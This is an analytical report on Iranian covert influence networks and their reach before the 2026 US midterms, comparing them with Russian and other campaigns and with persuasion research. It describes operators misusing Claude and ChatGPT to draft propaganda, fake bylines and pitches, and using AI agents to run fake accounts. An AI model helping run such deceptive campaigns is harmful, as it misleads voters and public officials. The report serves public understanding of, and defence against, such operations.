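According to The Record, the personas built relationships with American users before introducing political messages. Meta's written study, however, refers only to "attempted relationship-building" and says the network got hardly any response from real communities, so there can't have been many relationships to exploit.

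The last step was trying to return quickly after Meta removed the network in late 2025. Instead of building elaborate characters, the operators opened new accounts as fast as they could. They used some to try to take over conversations about protests and the government's crackdown inside Iran. Others were American personas that stayed mostly inactive, probably in reserve. The new accounts' activity was almost all comments. Automated systems caught some of the accounts, and Meta's staff removed the rest.

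Meta doesn't connect the network of dormant American personas to the network of activist and student personas it disclosed in August. It says it removed the accounts it could link to the first network.

The later network had about a tenth as many accounts and no reported experts or amplifiers. Its operators tagged accounts in nearly the same way, but now approached journalists and politicians as well as activists' accounts. Its posts focused more on American party politics and less on US policy in the Middle East, though both networks posted about Israel and the Palestinians.

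The only use of AI that Meta describes in the earlier network is for profile pictures. By late 2025, another government tracked by Meta was using AI far more widely and more inventively than Iran. The same March report describes a network run by the public relations wing of Pakistan's military, whose operators used AI to identify potential targets, write posts in English and Urdu, develop a website and create photorealistic "journalists" for video interviews.

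### The networks aimed at Africa and Azerbaijan

Meta's August report describes two other Iranian networks, and both were more elaborate than the one aimed at Americans.

The first network targeted people in Nigeria and South Africa, and to a lesser extent Kenya, Ethiopia and Sudan. It had 23 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, a Facebook Group and 11 Instagram accounts. Accounts posing as nurses, researchers and activists posted in Facebook Groups run by local activists, where they could reach people who already cared about a cause. They also commented on the network's own posts to make those posts seem popular. The posts attacked the West and argued against African governments normalising relations with Israel.

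The operators of the second network posed as Azerbaijani news outlets. They built a separate brand for each subject, with one criticising the European Union and another posting about religion. The brands' messages served Iran but avoided openly pro-Iranian language. Fake accounts boosted the brands' posts and commented under those of real Azerbaijani media, and the operators kept spare accounts in case they lost the active ones.

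Azerbaijan had been a target for years. Meta reported in March that in late 2025 it had removed another Iranian network aimed at the country. That network had more than 700 accounts and had been active since 2022. Some of its personas wrote in Russian and claimed to belong to the Azerbaijani community in Moscow. Others commented on news posts by the BBC and Radio Liberty. Meta traced both networks to Azerbaijanis living in Iran, and the earlier one also to some in Germany. Meta doesn't say whether the same people were involved in both.

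In all of these networks, as in the American one, the operators chose a group that Iran wanted to influence and invented members of it. They adapted the format to each place, using activist Groups in Africa, news brands in Azerbaijan and memes in the United States. Nothing in Meta's descriptions suggests that the American network was a major technical advance over the other two. It had fewer parts, and the only use of AI that Meta reports in any of the three was making content, such as graphics for Africans and videos for Azerbaijanis.

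### Open propaganda during the war

While these networks hid their origin, Iran openly published the AI-generated images and embassy memes described earlier. According to Tuquero, Iran has also long used fake news websites, hacking and internet shutdowns to influence opinion.

AI serves a different purpose in open propaganda than in a covert operation, because open propaganda doesn't hide its source. Nobody mistakes an animation with toy figures for footage of a battle, so its makers don't have to hide their use of AI, but a synthetic portrait of a student is useless once someone notices that it's synthetic. An embassy can also easily publish from one account because its name attracts attention, so it has little need for software that can impersonate hundreds of people. Agents would be much more useful to a covert operation, where most of the labour goes into maintaining false identities.

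During the war, Explosive Media's Lego-style videos openly took Iran's side but didn't show who was behind them. The TikTok accounts that Alethea found also praised Iran without revealing their operators. The accounts aimed at Americans concealed their operators' country and sympathies as well as their identity.

Covert accounts could also start openly supporting Iran. The network that Clemson researchers tied to the Revolutionary Guard had at least 61 accounts and published 59,403 original posts, according to The Jerusalem Post. Many of its accounts posing as Scottish and Irish people switched to war propaganda within a day. At about the same time, Meta's David Agranovich told reporters that the company had not yet seen significant new campaigns connected to the war, because operations "don't usually appear overnight", The Record reports. Building an audience takes months, so accounts that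 already have one are valuable when a war starts.

### What Iranian operators did with Claude

Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) eight days before the Times's story. The report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable ones and says they aren't typical of misuse.

According to a news report on the website of WDBO, a Florida radio station, nine of the cases were influence operations, and Iran was among the countries of origin. Radio Farda, the Persian-language service of RFE/RL, counts several cases connected to Iranian government and security bodies. It also mentions a network attributed to the Mojahedin-e Khalq, an exiled group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, so an influence operation by Iranians can be a campaign against the Iranian state.

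The known Iranian uses of Claude were mostly behind the scenes. DiResta reported that one was drafting propaganda doctrine. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Iranian actors in a surveillance case used Claude to help build and deploy a malicious Firefox extension that collected information about its users. The extension had no reported connection to fake Americans.

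Some groups in Anthropic's report created hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people and used them over a week to push the same political view, which sounds more like the Times's story. But WDBO's report doesn't say which country those groups came from, and the nine cases also involved Russia, Turkey and several other regions, so this shouldn't be counted as evidence about Iran.

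Anthropic says it may see an operation that uses Claude "while the operation is still being built", before any post reaches a social network. This helps explain why the Claude cases look different from Meta's. Meta finds fake accounts, such as the nurse's, and their posts, while an AI company may find the memo that proposed creating them. Neither necessarily sees the whole operation, so the fact that none of the reported Iranian cases involved running accounts doesn't prove that nobody in Iran was trying it.

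### "Bogus Bylines"

On 8 October 2026, three weeks after the Times's report, OpenAI disclosed an Iranian operation that its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented journalists. They then persuaded real publications to run the journalists' work, which Endless Mayfly mostly could not do.

They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under seven false names, including "Ervin B. Hoskins" and "Sophia Gonzalez", according to Iran Journal's German-language *Erfundene Journalisten* ("Invented Journalists", 2026). Most of the writers' biographies gave the United States as their home. The articles covered world politics, the Middle East and the conflict between Washington and Tehran. Samanyolu Haber's *OpenAI* (2026), in Turkish, names LA Progressive and Middle East Monitor among the outlets. Middle East Monitor's director, Daud Abdullah,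 said it would examine the articles and take the necessary steps.

The operators gave ChatGPT instructions in Persian. It checked and revised the articles and wrote the letters pitching them to editors. People supplied the false identities, set up social media accounts for them and used VPNs to hide their own location.

ChatGPT also helped the operators write comments in Persian and English, which they posted in bursts, often minutes apart. Iran Journal reports more than two dozen bursts of hostile Persian replies to posts by Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. Most of the comments got only a few likes, and many of those likes came from the operation's own accounts.

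In their internal reports, the operators claimed better results. They had ChatGPT prepare the figures, and they measured success by how many people had viewed the posts they commented on. By that measure, a reply to a post with a million views counts as a million views, even if nobody reads the reply. OpenAI called the figures misleading.

Such accounting would make sense for a contractor trying to impress a client. OpenAI couldn't establish who was behind the operation, but thought it resembled the work of companies that run opinion campaigns for money. The company didn't find a direct link to the Iranian government, according to Samanyolu Haber.

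OpenAI rates influence operations on a six-level scale by how far their material spreads. It rated the articles at level 4 and the comments at level 2. It had rated Storm-2035's 2025 posts at level 1, which it used for activity on one platform that real people hardly shared. One of the outlets that published the fake journalists had nearly two million Facebook followers, and some outlets promoted the articles on Facebook. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns to place stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

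AI may have contributed to this success, since an editor is more likely to consider a well-written article with a fluent cover letter. But the operators also chose small and medium-sized publications, which often have few staff to check a stranger's identity. OpenAI had closed all their accounts by August 2026, yet the latest article appeared in October, which hints that they could manage without ChatGPT. They may have written it earlier, switched to another model or done the work themselves.

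One of the seven names, "Michael Harrison", had already appeared in March, when Meta disclosed its Iranian cases, according to Iran Journal. The first article dates from July 2025, the same summer that the network of creators and amplifiers reached Instagram. The two operations may have shared staff or personas, as Endless Mayfly's campaigns had, but the name is too common to prove this by itself.

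### What was left to be new?

The table sets the reported features of the accounts aimed at Americans beside older Iranian examples.

| Feature | An earlier Iranian example | Who did the work in that example |
|---|---|---|
| Fake US residents | Dozens of personas on X from 2024 | People, with AI-generated photos |
| Political memes | Accounts supporting Scottish independence in 2014 | People |
| Offers to journalists | Endless Mayfly | People |
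| Tagging public figures | The network Meta removed in late 2025 | People, as far as Meta reported |
| AI-generated content | Storm-2035 in 2024 | ChatGPT wrote; people gave the instructions |
| Agents that open and run accounts | None publicly known | |

Axios reasonably judged that the tactics in Meta's August disclosure weren't especially novel, but that doesn't show whether the method the officials described was new. Axios was writing about a case study that doesn't mention agents, three weeks before the Times's story.

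Recorded Future's research also suggests continuity. It found that AI "accelerates and scales" what Iranian hackers were already doing without giving them new capabilities. In its full study, Recorded Future (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Iran's wider approach to the conflict, but warns that internet blackouts left large gaps in what outsiders could learn about Iran's use of AI.

The campaign may be new in being automated from end to end. Earlier Iranian campaigns had used AI to make faces for one network, write posts for another and prepare the figures for a third. In each case, people seem to have linked the stages by asking for a text, choosing an account and deciding what to do next. An agent could do that itself. It remains in doubt whether agents really did most of this work for the fake Americans. If they did, this would be the first publicly known Iranian campaign of its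 kind, but it would not put Iran ahead of everyone else, since IntelEye had also handed accounts to agents.

This would matter most after a takedown. When Meta removed the creators and amplifiers in late 2025, the operators had to choose between convincing characters and a large number of accounts, and they chose the larger number. The replacement accounts were so thinly developed that they did little except comment. An agent could write a biography for each new account, post in character and keep track of earlier conversations, so operators might no longer have to make that choice. They would still have to get past the platforms' checks. The network that Meta disclosed in August had only 35 accounts, so even if agents ran it, Iran had not yet shown that it could use agents to rebuild on a large scale.

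## Did the campaign reach or persuade anyone?

The fake American accounts found an audience, apparently a larger one than most state-backed campaigns attract. Nobody has published evidence that the accounts changed any American's beliefs or vote. The public record consists only of a count of 79,400 Instagram followers and two vague descriptions from Meta.

### From a follower to a vote

Suppose one of the fake students posts a joke about a Republican senator. For the joke to affect an election, someone has to see it, think differently because of it, and then vote differently or stay home. People drop out at every step, so a post that many people see may change almost no votes.

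| Step | What it measures | What is public about these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | Accounts that signed up for the posts | About 79,400 on Instagram |
| Views | Accounts that saw a post | "Moderate" reach, with no figure |
| Engagement | Likes, comments and shares | "Meaningful but limited", with no figure |
| Changed belief | People who think differently because of the posts | Nothing |
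| Changed action | People who vote, donate or protest differently | Nothing |

Both descriptions come from Axios, which attributes the first to Meta and the second to a Meta spokesperson. Neither appears in Meta's case study, and Meta hasn't said what numbers count as "moderate". Axios adds that state-backed campaigns have typically had low reach and engagement, so Meta may have meant moderate for a campaign of this kind, which might still be small compared with a popular American meme account.

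The follower count of 79,400 doesn't measure how many people saw the memes. Instagram doesn't show every post to every follower, and it also recommends posts to people who don't follow the account, so the audience could be smaller or larger.

Engagement is also hard to interpret. People may like a post because they agree with it or only because they find it funny, and an angry reply from a Republican counts as much as an approving one from a Democrat. Operators can also produce engagement themselves, as in the "Bogus Bylines" operation, where many of the likes on the operators' comments came from their own accounts. Meta hasn't said whether the operators produced any of the engagement in this case.

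None of the proposed collaborations with journalists and politicians succeeded, so the accounts had to rely on their own followers, Instagram's recommendations and ordinary sharing to reach people.

### What 79,400 followers amount to

Meta reports that about 79,400 accounts followed "one or more" of the 31 Instagram accounts, which is an average of at least about 2,561 followers per account. The average could be higher because Meta counted each follower only once, even if they followed several of the accounts.

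Dividing the number of different followers by the number of accounts can understate the average following per account, because it counts people who follow several accounts only once. Suppose two meme accounts have 100 followers each, and 50 people follow both. Together the accounts have 150 different followers, and dividing by two gives 75, although each account has 100. In general, if N accounts have U different followers and their separate follower counts add up to S, then S is at least U, so the true average S/N is at least U/N. The two are equal only if nobody follows more than one account.

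The same calculation works for the other networks in Meta's case studies that have an Instagram figure.

| Origin and main target | Instagram accounts | Followers of one or more | Minimum average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 31 | 79,400 | 2,561 |
| France and Spain, aimed at France and African countries | 6 | 5,400 | 900 |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | 96 | 77,200 | 804 |
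| Iran, aimed at African countries | 11 | 4,200 | 382 |
| Israel, aimed at several countries | 1,044 | 248,000 | 238 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, aimed at Europe and the United States | 16 | 500 | 31 |
| Russia, aimed mainly at France | 8 | 200 | 25 |

The network aimed at Americans had by far the most followers per account. It also had far more per account than the Iranian network that Meta disclosed in March, which was aimed at much the same audience. The March network had about 41,000 followers across 294 Instagram accounts, an average of at least 139 each.

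Comparing lower bounds can mislead because the overlap among accounts' followers may differ between networks. If nobody followed more than one of the accounts aimed at Americans, and the typical follower of the Azerbaijani network followed just over three of its accounts, the true averages would be equal. The Israeli network's average would match only if its typical follower followed nearly eleven of its accounts. That much overlap seems unlikely in a network that addressed eight countries, but Meta has not published the separate counts.

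The averages also depend on what the accounts were for. Many of the Israeli accounts existed to comment on the main accounts' posts and didn't need followers, so the low Israeli average doesn't mean that the main accounts were unpopular. If 1,000 of the 1,044 accounts were commenters with no followers, the other 44 would have averaged at least 5,600 followers.

Similarly, the meme accounts probably drew most of the followers among the 31 accounts aimed at Americans. Some of the 31 were personas, and people have more reason to follow a page of jokes than the personal profile of an unknown graphic designer. Axios attributes the whole following to the meme accounts. If there were five of them, to take an illustrative number, they would have averaged at least 15,900 followers each. A few popular meme accounts are a more likely explanation of these figures than a mass of bots, especially as there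 were only 35 accounts.

Other cases in the report suggest that volume and technical effort don't guarantee an audience. Doppelganger, the Russian campaign, favours "sheer output over persona building" and builds no audience. Its advertisements are usually blocked before anyone sees them, according to Meta. The Russian network in the last row of the table, which used invented analysts, had more elaborate AI personas than any other in the report. It spent about $6,400 on advertising and had about 200 followers on Instagram. The operators who addressed Americans gained far more followers without any reported advertising, and probably not because they had better technology.

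### Who were the followers?

Some of the followers may have been fake accounts. These can be made in large numbers, as someone did with 575,000 in Pakistan, and an operator can buy followers to make a new meme page look established. Even if every follower was a different American, they would be about one in 4,300 US residents.

A follower count doesn't show whether the campaign persuaded anyone. Some of the real followers may have come for the jokes, and someone can follow a meme account for months without knowing or caring what its owner thinks about immigration. Others presumably followed because they already disliked the Republican Party, so the memes would have changed their views little. The memes could still make them angrier or more likely to vote, but a follower count doesn't measure that either.

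Persuasion is hard to measure even with better data. A survey of the followers would probably find them more hostile to Republicans than the average American, but that hostility could be why they followed the accounts. Researchers would need to know what the followers thought beforehand and compare them with similar people who never saw the memes. Choosing at random who sees the posts would be a better test, but only the platform can do that.

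### Changing the conversation

In an interview published by Jackson and Hendrix, Darren Linvill of Clemson University says that much earlier research asked how Russian influence had affected individuals' behaviour or the results of votes. He thinks those aren't always the best outcomes to study, because an operation may be trying to change what people talk about. He and Patrick Warren, also of Clemson, recently tried to measure something other than belief.

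Their study, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers a Russian campaign called Storm-1516, which invented stories about the extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. According to one, his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. The operators put a story online, then used influencers to introduce it to communities that wanted to believe it. Ordinary users then repeated it without necessarily knowing where it came from. Linvill and Warren call this narrative laundering.

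The researchers examined 11 of these stories, which appeared over about a year and a half. Each contained a word that people had rarely or never used in connection with Zelenskyy, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The researchers counted the posts on X that mentioned him in the weeks before and after each story appeared, and how many of those posts contained the word. They read a large sample of the posts in full to check that they were interpreting the counts correctly.

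In the week after a story appeared, its share of the conversation averaged about 8%, up from close to zero. At that rate, if people wrote 100,000 posts about Zelenskyy that week, about 8,000 would have concerned the invented purchase. Linvill says any marketing company would celebrate such a result.

The 8% measures attention, since it includes anyone who used the word, even users who may have mocked or debunked the story. Linvill argues that attention can matter by itself, because policymakers may take a topic's prominence as a sign of what the public believes. A false story could then influence a politician without persuading many voters.

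This argument applies to the Iranian accounts because they tagged politicians and journalists directly. A congressional aide who kept seeing the same complaint from apparent constituents might overestimate how many people shared it. But a few dozen accounts could add little to that impression, because real people constantly post the same complaints.

The size of the Russian effect is not a good guide to any effect the Iranian campaign had. Storm-1516 had influencers with existing audiences, roughly the kind of help the Iranian operators sought through collaborations but failed to get. The Clemson method also depends on unusual words. "Cartier" was new to posts about Zelenskyy, but Americans had been posting memes against Republicans for years. Even with the Iranian posts, researchers would struggle to tell how much of that conversation came from the campaign.

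### What chat experiments can tell us

In experiments on persuasion by language models, volunteers usually state an opinion, discuss it with a model for several minutes, and then state it again. Another group has an unrelated conversation or none, and researchers estimate the effect by comparing how much opinions changed in each group. Because they assign volunteers to the groups at random, the experiment can show that the conversation with the model caused the difference.

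A large effect in a chat experiment would be a poor estimate of a meme's effect, because memes lack most of what could make these conversations persuasive. The volunteer has agreed to take part and reads the replies, and the model can answer that person's objections. Someone scrolling through Instagram may look at a meme for two seconds. The meme is the same for everyone who sees it and can't respond to their doubts.

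The comparison is better for replies and private messages, where an agent could argue with one person at length. A covert operation might have an advantage there, since people may trust a supposed fellow citizen more than something they know is a machine. But they are also freer than paid volunteers to ignore a stranger. Nobody has reported that the Iranian accounts held long conversations with ordinary Americans.

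### More propaganda, or more persuasion?

US officials worried about the midterms because AI was making influence campaigns easier to run. Drozdiak reported in October that officials and researchers feared foreign actors would target the 3 November vote with AI-planned campaigns, although it wasn't clear that any were doing so. Senator Mark Warner told her that AI tools could help foreign governments plan operations, choose audiences and make their interference more effective, which he called "a significant evolution in the threat". Her sources also feared that rivals would try to influence AI chatbots' answers, which could make false stories look more legitimate.

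The fear that chatbots would repeat an influence campaign's claims had some basis. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as Russia-linked and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. People who ask a chatbot about a candidate can encounter such claims without following a fake account, so follower counts wouldn't include them.

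DiResta is more cautious in her October analysis for Lawfare. She accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

The two positions are compatible, since the officials were describing what AI might let an adversary do and DiResta was asking whether it works. They differ on how much the ability to produce posts matters. Cheap, fluent text would solve propagandists' problem if they had been failing because they couldn't write enough convincing posts, but if they had been failing because few people paid attention, it would mostly give people more posts to ignore.

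The evidence from these campaigns favours the second explanation. The Iranian network attracted its followers with only 31 Instagram accounts, while IntelEye's agents ran about 1,000 accounts and, according to its co-founder, weren't very successful. But neither case is a proper test. The Iranian network's 35 accounts were far too few to show whether a swarm of agents could persuade people through the false consensus that the article in *Science* warns about.

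### What happened in the midterms

The president's party, which the fake accounts had mocked, lost the election. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and did better than polls and projections had suggested, according to *After the Vote*, a review by Open Measures, a company that monitors online platforms. This result would be expected even if the memes had no effect, because many Americans had their own reasons to vote against the president's party. The accounts had also been gone since at least August.

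Reports from election day mention little foreign activity. DiMolfetta (2026) wrote that afternoon, in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*, that an election security centre had reported limited threats. A bomb threat briefly forced voters out of an Ohio polling place, and equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering. By 9:30 p.m. Eastern time, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation, according to *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

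This is weak evidence that there was no such operation. A network of fake accounts is harder to notice than a bomb threat, which a polling station can report within minutes. The Iranian network gathered tens of thousands of followers before the public heard of it. Fewer people were also able to notice an operation this time. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that CISA, which had briefed reporters every few hours in 2024, would be "largely absent".

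Russia drew more attention than Iran in the last weeks of the campaign. Bond (2026), in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, reported for NPR on 23 October that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to tactics they had used in earlier elections. Talarico won his race despite the fake video, though he might have won by more without it.

After the vote, Open Measures reported large numbers of posts alleging election fraud. On election day, thousands of accounts spread reports of power cuts and faulty machines and suggested that the problems were meant to stop Republicans from voting. The prominent accounts and communities behind these rumours had promoted similar claims about earlier elections. The rumours faded considerably after President Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, and they didn't lead to disruptive protests.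 The president's remark seems to have affected the online conversation more than anything publicly attributed to the Iranian accounts.

American campaigns had also been using AI, but openly. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use it. If AI-made advertisements from real candidates didn't sway voters, a few meme accounts probably didn't either. The comparison is loose, however, because viewers know an advertisement is meant to win their vote but may not be on guard against a joke from an apparent fellow citizen. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, reported that researchers who met at Georgetown University days before the election still had basic questions about how effective AI is in politics.

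No official assessment of foreign influence on the 2026 vote had become public by early December. The 2024 assessment suggests that publication can take a long time. Intelligence agencies completed it in 2025, but it was still classified in September 2026. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) described its conclusions that month, citing people familiar with it. They said that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, and that Russia's was the most significant, but that the agencies had found no evidence that any foreign adversary successfully interfered. That finding doesn't measure how many Americans changed their minds because of foreign governments' posts.
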